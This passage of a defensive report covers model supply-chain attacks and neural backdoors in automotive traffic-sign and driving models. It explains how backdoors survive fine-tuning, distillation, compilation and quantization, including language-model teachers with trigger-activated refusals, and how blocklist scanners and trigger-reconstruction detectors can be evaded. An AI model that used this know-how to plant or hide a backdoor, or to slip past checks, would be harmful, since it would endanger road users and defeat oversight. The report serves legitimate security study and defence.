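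PyTorch's weights-only mode, which is meant to make pickle files safe to load, also had memory errors. Cherny found that it didn't check an array's stated size against the amount of data in the file. Meta closed Cato's report as out of scope in January 2026, and Cherny wrote in April as though the problem remained open, but it may already have been fixed. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-24747, that includes the same kind of size mismatch and affects versions before 2.10.0. OSV credits another researcher and doesn't mention Cato, so the two reports may concern different errors.

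### The wrong file under a familiar name

An attacker still has to get the file onto the engineer's computer. A name that looks right may be enough. Cherny gives the example of "meta-1lama", which replaces the first "l" of "llama" in Meta's repository name, "meta-llama", with the digit 1. Someone who copies the address from a forum post could easily miss the difference. An attacker can also take over the real publisher's account, in which case the name is correct.

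A repository name can also pass to a new owner. Suppose a university group publishes an encoder, a supplier puts its repository name into a build script, and the group later deletes its account. If the hosting site lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can publish a different model at the same address. The script will download that model the next time it runs, which may be years after anyone last checked that line.

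Smith and Ingram describe a late 2022 attack on PyTorch users that relied on a name collision. Someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index PyPI, while PyTorch's developers kept a genuine package with that name in a separate index for their test versions. Python's installer chose the public index when both were available, so users who typed the correct name got the malicious package. It collected user names, system settings and files from their home directories.

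### How a discarded prototype can harm production

Suppose the encoder that the research team downloaded for its traffic-sign prototype contains malicious code. When the engineer loads the file, the code runs with the engineer's permissions and, like the LiteLLM malware, can steal access keys. The encoder still works normally, and the demonstration goes ahead.

A month later the team chooses another encoder and deletes the first. The stolen keys remain valid until someone cancels them. If a stolen key gives write access to the supplier's store of production models, the attacker can replace a model there or change a label table. The supplier will then build its product from the altered file, which has no visible connection to the abandoned prototype.

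Malicious code on a shared conversion server could also alter the import tool itself. Every model converted afterward could then come out changed, even one from a trustworthy publisher. Deleting the file that carried the code wouldn't repair the server. The supplier would have to rebuild it and reconvert every model processed since it was first infected.

Smith and Ingram describe how researchers found configuration errors in the automated build process of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that would have let an attacker take over build computers and publish malicious releases. There is no public report of a model file starting this kind of attack at a car maker or supplier. The risk depends heavily on what the prototype team's computers can reach, and companies often give research teams broad access because it is convenient.

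### Formats, checksums and registries

The simplest precaution is to use a weights-only format such as safetensors. It removes the danger of pickle files, and both Cherny and Unit 42 present it as the safer choice. But the Salesforce and Apple libraries worked only with safetensors files and still ran code from the settings. TI's main import route takes ONNX or TFLite, so an engineer has to load a safetensors model in another program and export it first, and that program may have its own flaws.

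A pinned hash is a checksum that a company records when it approves a file and compares with every later copy. It stops a build if a publisher, a hijacker or the new owner of an old name has changed the file. As the ONNX case shows, the company has to keep the recorded checksum somewhere the publisher can't change it. The company must also pin everything it downloads, including settings and Python code, because a checksum of the weights alone would have missed the attack through Hydra. A pinned hash can't help if the approved copy was already malicious.

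Larger companies can run an internal model registry, a store of approved files that their build computers use in place of public sites. Staff then have to get a repository name right only once, when they add the model. The registry can also record which projects used each file, so staff can find the affected projects quickly when a warning arrives. Engineers also need to block the public source. As the torchtriton attack shows, a private store gives little protection if the download tool also checks a public site and gives priority to the files there, which is a common mistake.

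### Isolated conversion machines

Cherny, like Smith and Ingram, recommends opening models in isolated environments, away from production systems. Model conversion is well suited to isolation because an import tool needs the model, the sample images and the settings, and returns a folder of artifacts. It doesn't need an engineer's passwords, access to other projects or the keys a company uses to sign its software.

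A supplier can therefore start a fresh virtual machine for each conversion, install the tools, disconnect it from the network, run the import, copy out the artifacts and delete the machine. Malicious code would find few secrets there, have no network connection to send them over, and be deleted with the machine before the next project. However, a script that tries to download a missing model will fail without a connection, and someone will have to diagnose the failure.

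Even on an isolated machine, code from a malicious file can change the conversion's output before the supplier copies it out. Repeating the conversion on a second machine and comparing the results may not reveal the change, because the same file could compromise both machines in the same way. Keeping the signing keys elsewhere prevents their theft, but a signing server that accepts whatever the conversion machine sends will put a valid signature on a tampered model.

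Even so, isolation is probably the most useful of these controls against malicious code, because it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. The other controls mostly depend on knowing which format, source or software version is dangerous.

### Why patching lags behind

Patching closes known flaws, but new ones may follow quickly. On May 19, 2026, NVIDIA told TensorRT users to install version 10.16.1 to fix an earlier memory error, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). Eight weeks later, 10.16.1 was also listed as vulnerable. NeMo users who had installed version 2.3.2 to fix the flaw Unit 42 found needed 2.6.1 to fix the one Cherny found. In July, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another way for a saved NeMo model to run code, and NVIDIA has issued an update for that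 too.

Suppliers can't always install a fix when it appears. Texas Instruments (TI) SDK 11.2 installs TI's own builds of ONNX Runtime 1.15.0 and TFLite 2.12.0, according to the *TI TVM User's Guide*. A supplier that replaced them with the latest public versions could lose the parts TI added for its chips, so it generally has to wait for TI to release new builds. The version numbers don't show whether TI has added security fixes to the current ones. General-purpose systems can also go without available fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in the bookworm and trixie releases of the Linux distribution as vulnerable, though PyTorch 2.10.0 contains the fix.

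Vehicle development also delays updates to import tools, because a new version may convert the same model slightly differently, and the supplier may then have to repeat some of its tests. Late in development, that is a strong reason to keep the old version, which is less dangerous if the conversion runs on an isolated machine.

### What file scanners miss

File scanners search models for suspicious contents before anyone loads them. Many check pickle files against a list of forbidden function names, such as those that can run commands or open network connections. These scanners can catch careless attacks, but attackers can easily avoid the names on the list.

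Unit 42 explains the weakness using a list of forbidden function names that Hydra's developers added after the flaws became known. Hydra checked the requested function's name against the list, but Python often lets a program reach the same function under several names, so an attacker could use one that wasn't listed. NVIDIA's repair of NeMo works better because it looks up what a name refers to and accepts only expected components.

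A scanner also has to interpret a file exactly as the loading program will. If the file is damaged or packed in an unusual way, the scanner may fail to read it, while Python still runs the instructions before the damage. Scanners may also not cover every format or flaw. Unit 42 reported in January 2026 that Hugging Face didn't mark NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe and gave users no easy way to see the settings inside them. The TensorRT attacks need only a wrong length or position in an ONNX file, not a forbidden function. Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner that it says can detect the Hydra attacks, but buyers should ask which formats and flaws a scanner covers.

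### Why these controls don't find a backdoor

Suppose the encoder contains no malicious code, only a backdoor in its 86 million weights. Safetensors will store those weights like any others, and the pinned hash will confirm that the supplier has the same backdoored file it approved. A scanner looking for code will find none, and a fully patched import tool on the isolated machine will convert the model normally, because nothing in the file attacks the computer.

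The controls check where a file came from, whether it has changed, and what it does to the computer. A backdoor affects what the network outputs for certain images. Observing this effect requires running the network on those images, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

TI's TIDLRunner can compare the outputs of a compiled network with those of the original 32-bit version to show developers how much accuracy was lost through rounding. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was in the original and survived conversion, because the two versions' outputs will agree even on images that contain the trigger.

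## Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning, distillation and compilation?

A backdoor can survive each of these steps, although many don't. Researchers have built some that withstand fine-tuning on clean data, some that pass from a teacher network to its student, and some that stay inactive until a developer compiles the model. Simpler ones often disappear, so a supplier may remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. The experiments mostly test one step at a time, on robots, image benchmarks and language models, and none follows a model all the way to a car.

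### Why clean training data may not remove a backdoor

Fine-tuning reduces the model's error L on the training images by repeatedly changing each weight w to w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. If none of the supplier's photographs contains the trigger, the backdoor adds nothing to L, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to remove it. The backdoor weakens only if the weights it depends on change for some other reason.

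Backdoors often survive these steps, but fine-tuning can disable some of them. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2019 attack that relied on the user leaving some layers unchanged. Its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer.

Other weights barely move because their gradient, ∂L/∂w, is close to zero. In the traffic-sign example, the final layer has to learn 60 kinds of sign from scratch, while the encoder already produces useful descriptions of images and needs only small corrections. An attacker who publishes an encoder has no access to the final layer, but the encoder is a better place to hide a backdoor because fine-tuning changes it less.

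### A backdoor in the weights that barely move

The INFUSE attack relies on this difference. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on vision-language-action models that control robot arms. Alpamayo belongs to the same broad family of models, but it outputs a driving path.

The researchers first fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the arm's position. They then trained a backdoor into the stable parts only, with an everyday object as the trigger. They fine-tuned the result on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would, and compared their attack with BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same kind of model.

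| Attack success after clean fine-tuning | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulated LIBERO tasks | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulated LIBERO tasks | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulated SimplerEnv tasks | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, three tasks on a real arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning seems to depend mostly on where in the model it is. When Zhou and colleagues spread the backdoor over the whole OpenVLA model, the attack's success rate on the LIBERO tasks after fine-tuning was 42.2%, compared with 10.8% when they put it only into the parts that fine-tuning changes most. The comparison with BadVLA is less informative, because the INFUSE team ran BadVLA itself and because BadVLA's design assumes that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning, which this test ruled out.

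"Attack success" also has a weaker meaning here than in the traffic-sign example. It measures how often the robot fails at its task, so an arm that freezes counts the same as one that makes the movement the attacker chose. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the backdoored model succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger object and 2.0% with it, while a normal model succeeded 96.9% of the time without it and 96.2% with it. The attack success rate is therefore (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 96.6%, where the last factor penalizes an attack that harms normal performance. In one plotted path, clean fine-tuning had partly corrected the arm's course, so the chosen movement may survive fine-tuning less well than the failure does.

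The real-arm result is weaker evidence because even the normal model completed only 29.3% of its attempts. When the task was to put an object into a box, the trigger lowered the success rate from 18% to 2%, which is an attack success rate of 88.9% under the formula. The team also identified the stable parts by fine-tuning on some of the task groups used in the final test. A real attacker would know less about the user's data, although the image-processing part would probably also change little during fine-tuning on other data.

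The traffic-sign encoder corresponds to that image-processing part. A supplier should therefore assume that a backdoor designed this way could survive its fine-tuning.

The research team's prototype is even more exposed, because the team leaves the encoder unchanged. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar arrangement, in which the user freezes the downloaded network and learns only a "visual prompt", a border of pixels that the software adds around every image. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, a backdoored ResNet-50 network assigned 98.7% of triggered images to the attacker's class, although the attacker had no control over the user's prompt. The backdoor is designed to respond only when a learned prompt and the trigger are both present, so someone who tests the downloaded network alone could easily miss it.

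### A backdoor that fine-tuning activates

Poison-then-Hide uses the supplier's fine-tuning to activate the backdoor. Jin and colleagues train an encoder on the backdoor together with a task similar to the one they expect the user (here, the supplier) to fine-tune it for. They then train the encoder to stop responding to the trigger. This suppresses the response but leaves much of what produces it in the weights, and the user's fine-tuning on clean data brings the response back.

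In one test, a ResNet-50 encoder classified aerial photographs into 45 categories. The attack succeeded on 0.01% of triggered images before fine-tuning and 87% afterward, when the model's accuracy on clean photographs was 93%. A supplier that tested the encoder before fine-tuning it would have missed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

The result closest to the traffic-sign example involves DINOv2, which Texas Instruments also offers for its chips. The attacker used one collection of aerial photographs, and the user fine-tuned on another. The attack succeeded on 55.8% of triggered images, or 39.7% counting only images the model would otherwise have put in a different class. A majority vote over five independent frames would lower the 39.7% only to about 31%.

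The attacker has to guess the user's task. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoored encoder for house numbers, then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. Both tasks use the classes 0 to 9, but the stricter success rate was 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits, against 45.2% after fine-tuning on house numbers. Traffic signs would be easy to guess, since their designs are standardized and public photographs are plentiful, but a supplier's private camera task would be harder.

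The tests also add the trigger digitally, as a faint pattern over the whole image. On a road, the attacker would need a physical version that still works as the distance and light change. That makes the attack less practical than it looks from the percentages, unless the attacker can also alter the software that prepares the camera frames.

Training fewer weights may not avoid the problem. Jin and colleagues tested LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The user trained only 2.54% of the parameters, and the attack success rate still reached 55%. This was a single run on a small network, so the rate could easily be different in another run or on another network.

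### When the fine-tuning data is poisoned

A clean downloaded model can also acquire a backdoor during fine-tuning. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) demonstrated this with VaViM, a published "world model" that predicts the next frames of a driving video. A second network, VaVAM, uses the world model's internal description of the future to plan the car's path. The attacker adds doctored video sequences to the data a developer uses to fine-tune the world model, without altering the published checkpoint. *BadDreamer* shows what a corrupted network can do to the software that depends on it, but doesn't test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the backdoor is introduced at that stage.

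In the doctored sequences, a particular kind of rider approaches in the first four frames and is missing from the next four. The world model learns to predict an empty road whenever that rider appears. With 5% of the sequences doctored, the fine-tuned model left the rider out of its prediction in 92.5% of tests where that rider appeared. In 90.3%, the planning network planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped. Both errors occurred in 86.2% of tests, compared with 12.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. A rider in different clothes caused both errors 24.6% of the time, so the backdoor sometimes also responds to similar road users.

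The planning network had learned only from correct driving paths, but that didn't protect it, because it planned from the world model's description of the road. The same could happen in the traffic-sign case. Even if the supplier labeled every photograph correctly for the final layer and the car maker programmed cruise control perfectly, a wrong description from the encoder could still reach both.

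Shuai and colleagues tested one pair of networks on recorded video, so no car followed the planned path and the camera view never changed in response. The number of triggered tests is also unclear. An appendix lists 28 validation sequences for the 5% setting, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%, so the main results presumably come from another set.

Choosing a trustworthy encoder gives the supplier little protection if outsiders can add to its own collection of sign photographs. Companies do leave training images exposed, as Minieye did.

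### Distillation from a backdoored teacher

A backdoor can reach a student with new weights only through its teacher's outputs, so how much of that output the supplier copies makes a large difference. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing "30 km/h", 7% for "80 km/h" and 3% for everything else. The supplier can use only the top answer as a label, or it can train the student to reproduce all the probabilities. The student usually learns more from the full set of probabilities because they show which signs the teacher treats as similar.

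Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two ways to distil a language model. In sequence distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word at every position. The teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse at least 98.5% of instructions that contained a trigger. The students trained either on answers to ordinary questions or on meaningless sequences of numbers.

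| What the student copied | Average refusal rate with a trigger | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's number sequences | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Teacher's answers to questions | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Teacher's probabilities on number sequences | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| Teacher's probabilities on questions | 31.0% | 85.5% |

Before distillation, the students refused 2.2% of the triggered instructions on average, so the two kinds of sequence distillation transferred essentially none of the backdoor. Text from the teacher contains little evidence of a backdoor if the trigger never appears in it, but the teacher's full probabilities seem to contain more, even then. The highest refusal rates came from a trigger made of words that are common in the distillation questions, which probably gave the students more to learn from.

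Other knowledge transferred more easily. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Students that copied only the teachers' answers to ordinary questions improved their average GPQA score from 26.3% to 31.1%, the same as students that copied the probabilities. At least in this test, copying only the answers was safer and transferred knowledge the developer might want just as well.

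The student models' refusals were worded differently from the one planted in the teacher, and the researchers used another language model to recognize them. An attacker who needs one exact output, such as "80 km/h", might therefore have less success. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

For traffic signs, this suggests that a supplier would lower the risk by copying only the teacher's top answers. The protection would fail if the trigger appeared in the supplier's photographs, because a backdoored teacher would label a triggered 30 km/h sign as 80 and the student would learn to associate the trigger with that label directly. The photographs probably wouldn't include a rare sticker, but they would certainly include wet roads or low sun.

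Developers of image models also often train a student to match a teacher's internal numbers, such as the encoder's 768 outputs. This gives the student more detail than the probabilities for 60 signs. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test this method, but a supplier shouldn't assume it is safer than logit distillation.

### A clean teacher with poisoned data

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can plant a backdoor in a student model by poisoning only the images used for distillation, even when the teacher is trustworthy and doesn't respond to the attacker's trigger.

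If an attacker adds a mark to pictures of deer and labels them as frogs, the clean teacher still recognizes the deer. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities then learns to ignore the mark. In tests on CIFAR-10, this ordinary attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the student learned only from the labels, and almost never when it learned only from the teacher.

Ma and colleagues instead turned the deer pictures into adversarial examples, altering them so that they still looked like deer to a person but the clean teacher classified them as frogs. They then added the mark to these pictures, and the student learned to connect the mark with frogs because the teacher's output and the label agreed. When they later put the mark on ordinary deer pictures, the student classified up to 100% of them as frogs. The rate depended heavily on how they had altered the training images, and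 one well-known method reached at most 13%.

The attack succeeded about 75% of the time when the researchers had altered only 500 images, which is 10% of the deer pictures and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The success rate stayed at 99% or above even when they shrank the student from 11.2 million to 3.0 million parameters.

The backdoored students also had attack success rates of 90% to 98% on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. But some clean students were already easy to confuse. One put 39% of the marked dogs in the attacker's cat category, so the 98% for its backdoored counterpart overstates what the attack added.

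In the traffic-sign case, the attacker would upload altered photographs of 30 km/h signs and hope the supplier collected them. A person checking the pictures would see nothing wrong, but the supplier's trusted teacher would label them as 80 km/h signs. To find alterations that fool the teacher, the attacker needs access to it or to a very similar model. This is easy if the teacher is a public encoder. It would be harder if the supplier had fine-tuned the teacher privately, though alterations that fool one network sometimes fool a related one.

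### How compilation can activate a backdoor

Computers round most numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Near 100 million, the format can represent only every eighth whole number, so the 1 is lost in rounding. Compilers merge and reorder a network's operations to make it faster. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the compiler replaces ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equal but can give a slightly different result on a computer.

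These differences are normally harmless. Chen and colleagues compiled three image networks with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, for both a CPU and a GPU. On 100 random images each, the outputs before and after compilation differed by less than about a millionth, and the chosen class never changed.

The attack makes one of these tiny differences decide the network's answer. The attacker sets a threshold inside the network so that an image containing the trigger falls just below it in the original version and just above it in the compiled one. Crossing the threshold makes the later layers output the attacker's chosen class. An ordinary image stays below the threshold in both versions.

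The researchers tried this on six image networks with the same three compilers and both kinds of processor. Before compilation, the attack did no better than chance, about 10% with ten classes. After compilation, it succeeded on 96.6% to 100% of triggered images. On clean images, the compiled and uncompiled versions of each network chose the same class at least 99.91% of the time. The compilers were official and unmodified, so checking them for tampering would not have helped.

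The attack also had a 100% success rate with TensorRT, the tool in NVIDIA's DriveOS SDK. That test used one small network and CIFAR-10 images, so it doesn't show how the attack would perform on a driving model or an in-car computer.

An attacker can even design a backdoor to work with only one compiler. Chen and colleagues made a network whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor, but only at chance level in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. If a supplier tested such a model compiled for a PC, then recompiled it for the car's chip, the backdoor could be inactive during testing but work in the car.

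Compilation can cause similar errors by accident. In 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face, the researchers found patterns that changed the prediction after compilation, although nobody was known to have planted them. They searched for inputs on which the two highest scores were almost tied, where a tiny difference can reverse the order.

The supplier fine-tunes the traffic-sign encoder after downloading it and before compiling it. Fine-tuning would shift the values around the attacker's threshold by far more than a millionth, which would probably disable this kind of backdoor. The attack is better suited to later stages, such as when a customer compiles a ready-made SDK model unchanged, or when an intruder can edit the supplier's finished weights.

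### Why quantization gives an attacker more room

Quantization changes numbers much more than compilation does. In the earlier 8-bit example, the levels are about 0.03 apart, so rounding can move a value by up to 0.016. That is more than 10,000 times the differences Chen and colleagues measured in the outputs of compiled networks, though the two figures describe different points in a network.

Rounding a model's weights could activate a hidden backdoor. Suppose a network has a backdoor that raises the score for "80 km/h" when the trigger is present, and 100 small weights of −0.012 that together lower the same score by 1.2. The two effects cancel, so the original model behaves normally. If the 8-bit levels for weights are 0.03 apart, each of the small weights rounds to zero and no longer cancels the backdoor's effect.

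Researchers had built models that become backdoored after quantization before anyone tried the same with compilers, and Chen and colleagues cite four studies of these quantization attacks. Rounding of weights is fairly easy to predict because it follows fixed rules and many chip vendors publish their tools. An attacker could download the same SDK as the supplier and test the conversion in advance. Rounding of a layer's outputs is harder to predict because the range often depends on the supplier's own sample images.

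Fine-tuning before quantization would probably disturb such a precise balance, as it would before compilation. But an ordinary backdoor already works in the 32-bit model, and quantization is supposed to preserve what a network does. A strong backdoor may therefore survive for the same reason that the network still recognizes signs. Chen and colleagues tested their attack only with floating-point numbers, down to 16 bits, so their results don't show what happens at 8 bits.

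### How well the experiments represent a car maker's work

The traffic-sign recognizer is an image classifier, so the tests by Jin and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues are the closest match, though they are much simpler than a product. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and most of the distilled students classified only 70% to 82% of the clean images correctly, which no supplier would accept for speed limits. A supplier would train for longer on more varied photographs, which might weaken a backdoor or train it into the student more thoroughly.

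The robot experiments are more relevant to driving models like Alpamayo. But a company adapting such a model may have thousands of hours of video, far more than a robotics team usually collects for a few tabletop tasks. The INFUSE attack depends on the image-processing weights barely changing during fine-tuning, and it is unknown whether that would hold after so much training.

The language-model results are the weakest basis for a numerical estimate. A student image model probably also inherits more of the backdoor when it copies the teacher's full probabilities than when it copies only the top answer, but there is no reason to expect the same 85.5%.

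These experiments also favor the attacker in some ways. The researchers usually knew what kind of data the user would have, and they chose the triggers and the target classes. They didn't have to get a supplier to choose their poisoned encoder over several others, or make a mark on a sign work in the rain. But these are early attacks by small academic teams, and a well-funded attacker could spend months testing attacks with a supplier's public SDK.

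Multiplying the success rates would not give a valid estimate of survival through the whole route, because the studies used different models and different definitions of success, and a backdoor designed for one step may fail at another. An attacker who can replace the supplier's model after fine-tuning and distillation doesn't need a backdoor that survives either of them.

### Starting again from a trusted model

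A supplier that suspects the encoder can discard it and retrain the recognizer from an encoder it trusts. This removes a backdoor in the old weights because none of those weights remain. Retraining is expensive, but it is the best remedy when the suspicion is serious.

The supplier must keep the old model's influence out of the new one. Distilling the old recognizer into the new one so that both behave alike could pass the backdoor on. Labels that the old encoder produced are also suspect. Poisoned images can put a backdoor into the replacement as well, as BadDreamer and the clean-teacher attack show.

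Replacing only part of a suspect model may achieve little. When Zhou and colleagues tried a defense that resets selected parts, the INFUSE attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time with 20% of them reset. Changing the camera image didn't help much either. The attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time under heavy JPEG compression, presumably because the trigger is a whole object and remains recognizable in a poor picture.

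### Pruning and longer fine-tuning

Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because the backdoor may depend on them. Jin and colleagues tried pruning on the ResNet-50 encoder for aerial photographs. They also tried MIMIC, which repairs the model by distilling a new encoder with the help of a clean reference model. The table shows how often the attack succeeded right after each repair and after more fine-tuning on clean photographs.

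| Repair | Right after the repair | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None, encoder as published | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| Pruning the published encoder | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Pruning the fine-tuned model | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC on the published encoder, clean reference | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, clean reference | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC on the published encoder, pruned reference | 3.8% | 47.5% |
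| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, pruned reference | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Pruning the fine-tuned model also lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 93% to 62%. Fine-tuning it again restored the accuracy but more than doubled the attack's success rate. A supplier that measured the backdoor right after a repair and then continued training would underestimate the risk from the final model.

MIMIC worked best with a truly clean reference model. A supplier that has one could build the recognizer on it instead of the suspect encoder, unless the suspect encoder is much better at the task. Jin and colleagues had more success with a specialized detector that also repairs the encoder, but it works only on CLIP, one family of image encoders.

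The same results suggest that longer fine-tuning is not a reliable defence. It probably removes some simple backdoors, because the weights have more opportunity to change. But the supplier usually can't measure whether it has worked without knowing the trigger, and with Poison-then-Hide the fine-tuning itself may activate the backdoor. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning can erase their backdoor when most of the images the attacker poisoned reappear in the user's data with correct labels, which a supplier would achieve only by luck. Training on signs with many kinds of dirt, stickers and damage might occasionally include something close to the trigger, and it is worth doing anyway because real signs look like that.

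### Comparing the model before and after conversion

Developers can use TIDLRunner to compare a model's outputs before and after conversion, which may catch a faulty conversion, a missing layer or a swapped label table. But the compiler attack shows that this comparison can miss a backdoor, whether it works only after conversion or in both versions.

A supplier couldn't identify an attack by checking how often the original and compiled versions of a network disagree on clean photographs. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, backdoored networks disagreed with their compiled versions on at most 0.09% of clean images, compared with up to 0.06% for clean networks. A stricter comparison of the exact scores wouldn't help much, because clean images don't cross the attacker's threshold and their scores stay nearly the same.

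The comparison becomes useful when the test images might contain the trigger. A large disagreement on one marked sign would be a strong warning, even if the supplier didn't know why the mark mattered. The supplier should therefore include damaged, dirty and altered signs, and run the exact file that will go into the car on the same type of chip the car uses. If the supplier later changes the compiler version or the quantization settings, the result is a new model and the comparison needs to be run again.

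## Can testing find a backdoor before release?

Testing can find some backdoors, mainly those with a small, fixed trigger. Ordinary validation, which measures accuracy on a large set of normal images, finds very few. Specialized detectors do better, but they miss some backdoored networks and flag some clean ones. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design a backdoor to avoid it.

### Why more driving data helps so little

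Suppose a trigger appears by chance in a fraction q of camera images. The probability that none of N independent test images contains it is (1 − q)^N. If the trigger appears once in a million images and the supplier tests 100,000, the chance of missing it is about 90%. The supplier would need about three million images for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Successive video frames aren't independent, so the 100,000 frames that a camera records in less than an hour at 30 frames per second amount to fewer than 100,000 independent images.

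Testers could also miss the trigger even if the test includes it. The backdoored sign recognizer described earlier misreads about 2% of ordinary photographs, so a test on 100,000 photographs produces about 2,000 errors. Testers would notice one more, on a 30 km/h sign with an odd mark, only if they investigated every error. Yet a million cars that each pass 50 signs a day would encounter a trigger that appears on one sign in a million about 50 times a day.

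The attacker also chooses how rare the trigger is. If the trigger is a sticker with a new design, q is zero, because no driving recorded before the attacker puts it up can contain it. A backdoor triggered by rain is much easier to find, because the test set should contain thousands of rainy images and accuracy on them would drop sharply. The supplier would still have to report accuracy in rain separately, since an overall average could hide the drop.

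### Reconstructing the trigger

Some detectors work backwards from the network to the trigger. They take clean images, pick a class the attacker might have chosen, and search for the smallest change that moves all the images into that class. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that later detectors often use for comparison, looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ xᵢ + m ⊙ p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

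In this formula, x₁ to xₙ are the clean images, f is the network and t is the suspected target class. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the original pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. L is the classification error, which is small when the network outputs t. The term ‖m‖₁ measures the size of the patch by adding up the mask values, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small patches.

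The detector repeats the search for every class and compares the patch sizes. Making a clean network read any sign as "80 km/h" normally takes a large patch. If a patch covering 1% of the image is enough for that class, and the other 59 classes need 15% or more, the network probably has a backdoor that makes it read signs as "80 km/h".

This takes a lot of computing. Checking a recognizer with 60 classes takes 60 searches if the backdoor affects every sign, but 60 × 59 = 3,540 if it turns only one kind of sign into one other kind. Much of the work on faster methods comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020 to detect backdoors (which it calls trojans). The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a detector called K-Arm that spends most of its time on the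 classes whose patches shrink fastest. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier detectors.

The search also needs gradients, which show how changing each pixel would change the output, and a compiled model normally doesn't provide them. The supplier therefore has to scan the recognizer before compilation, but that scan would miss a backdoor that becomes active only when the model is compiled. Scanning the downloaded encoder alone is also difficult, because it has no sign classes to search until the supplier adds and trains the final layer.

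### Looking for traces inside the network

Weight analysis is a fast method that looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters without running the network on any images. Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small networks when the tester has similar networks for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Other detectors examine activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. TrojAI researchers found, for example, that a trigger word in a backdoored language model draws the model's attention away from the rest of the sentence. The tester can see this effect only with an input that contains the trigger, or a good guess at it from one of the reconstruction methods.

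A tester can also train a classifier to tell clean networks from backdoored ones by their weights, activations or reconstructed triggers. This requires many example networks. The training set for TrojAI's street-sign round had 288, half of them backdoored. One of the program's detectors gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in examples. A supplier would have to train a similar collection with its own architecture and sign photographs, or trust a detector trained on someone else's networks.

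That trust may be misplaced, because such detectors easily overfit. Reese and colleagues report that many of them still worked when the architecture or dataset changed but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. If a supplier fine-tunes its recognizer in an unusual way, a detector that did well in the competition could give it a meaningless score.

### What TrojAI's results mean for a supplier

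TrojAI tested detectors on networks that the detectors' developers had not seen. It scored the detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The last column of the table estimates how many backdoored networks a detector would catch at a tolerable false alarm rate, taken here as 5%, which an AUC alone doesn't show. The estimate assumes that the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not.

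| Networks tested | AUC of trigger-reconstruction detectors | Estimated share caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–2021 | 0.61 to 0.93 | 11% to 67% |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 45% |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 67% |

The street-sign round is the closest match to the traffic-sign recognizer. By this estimate, a detector as good as the one in the table would miss more than half of the backdoored networks, even though their triggers were patches, which reconstruction works best on.

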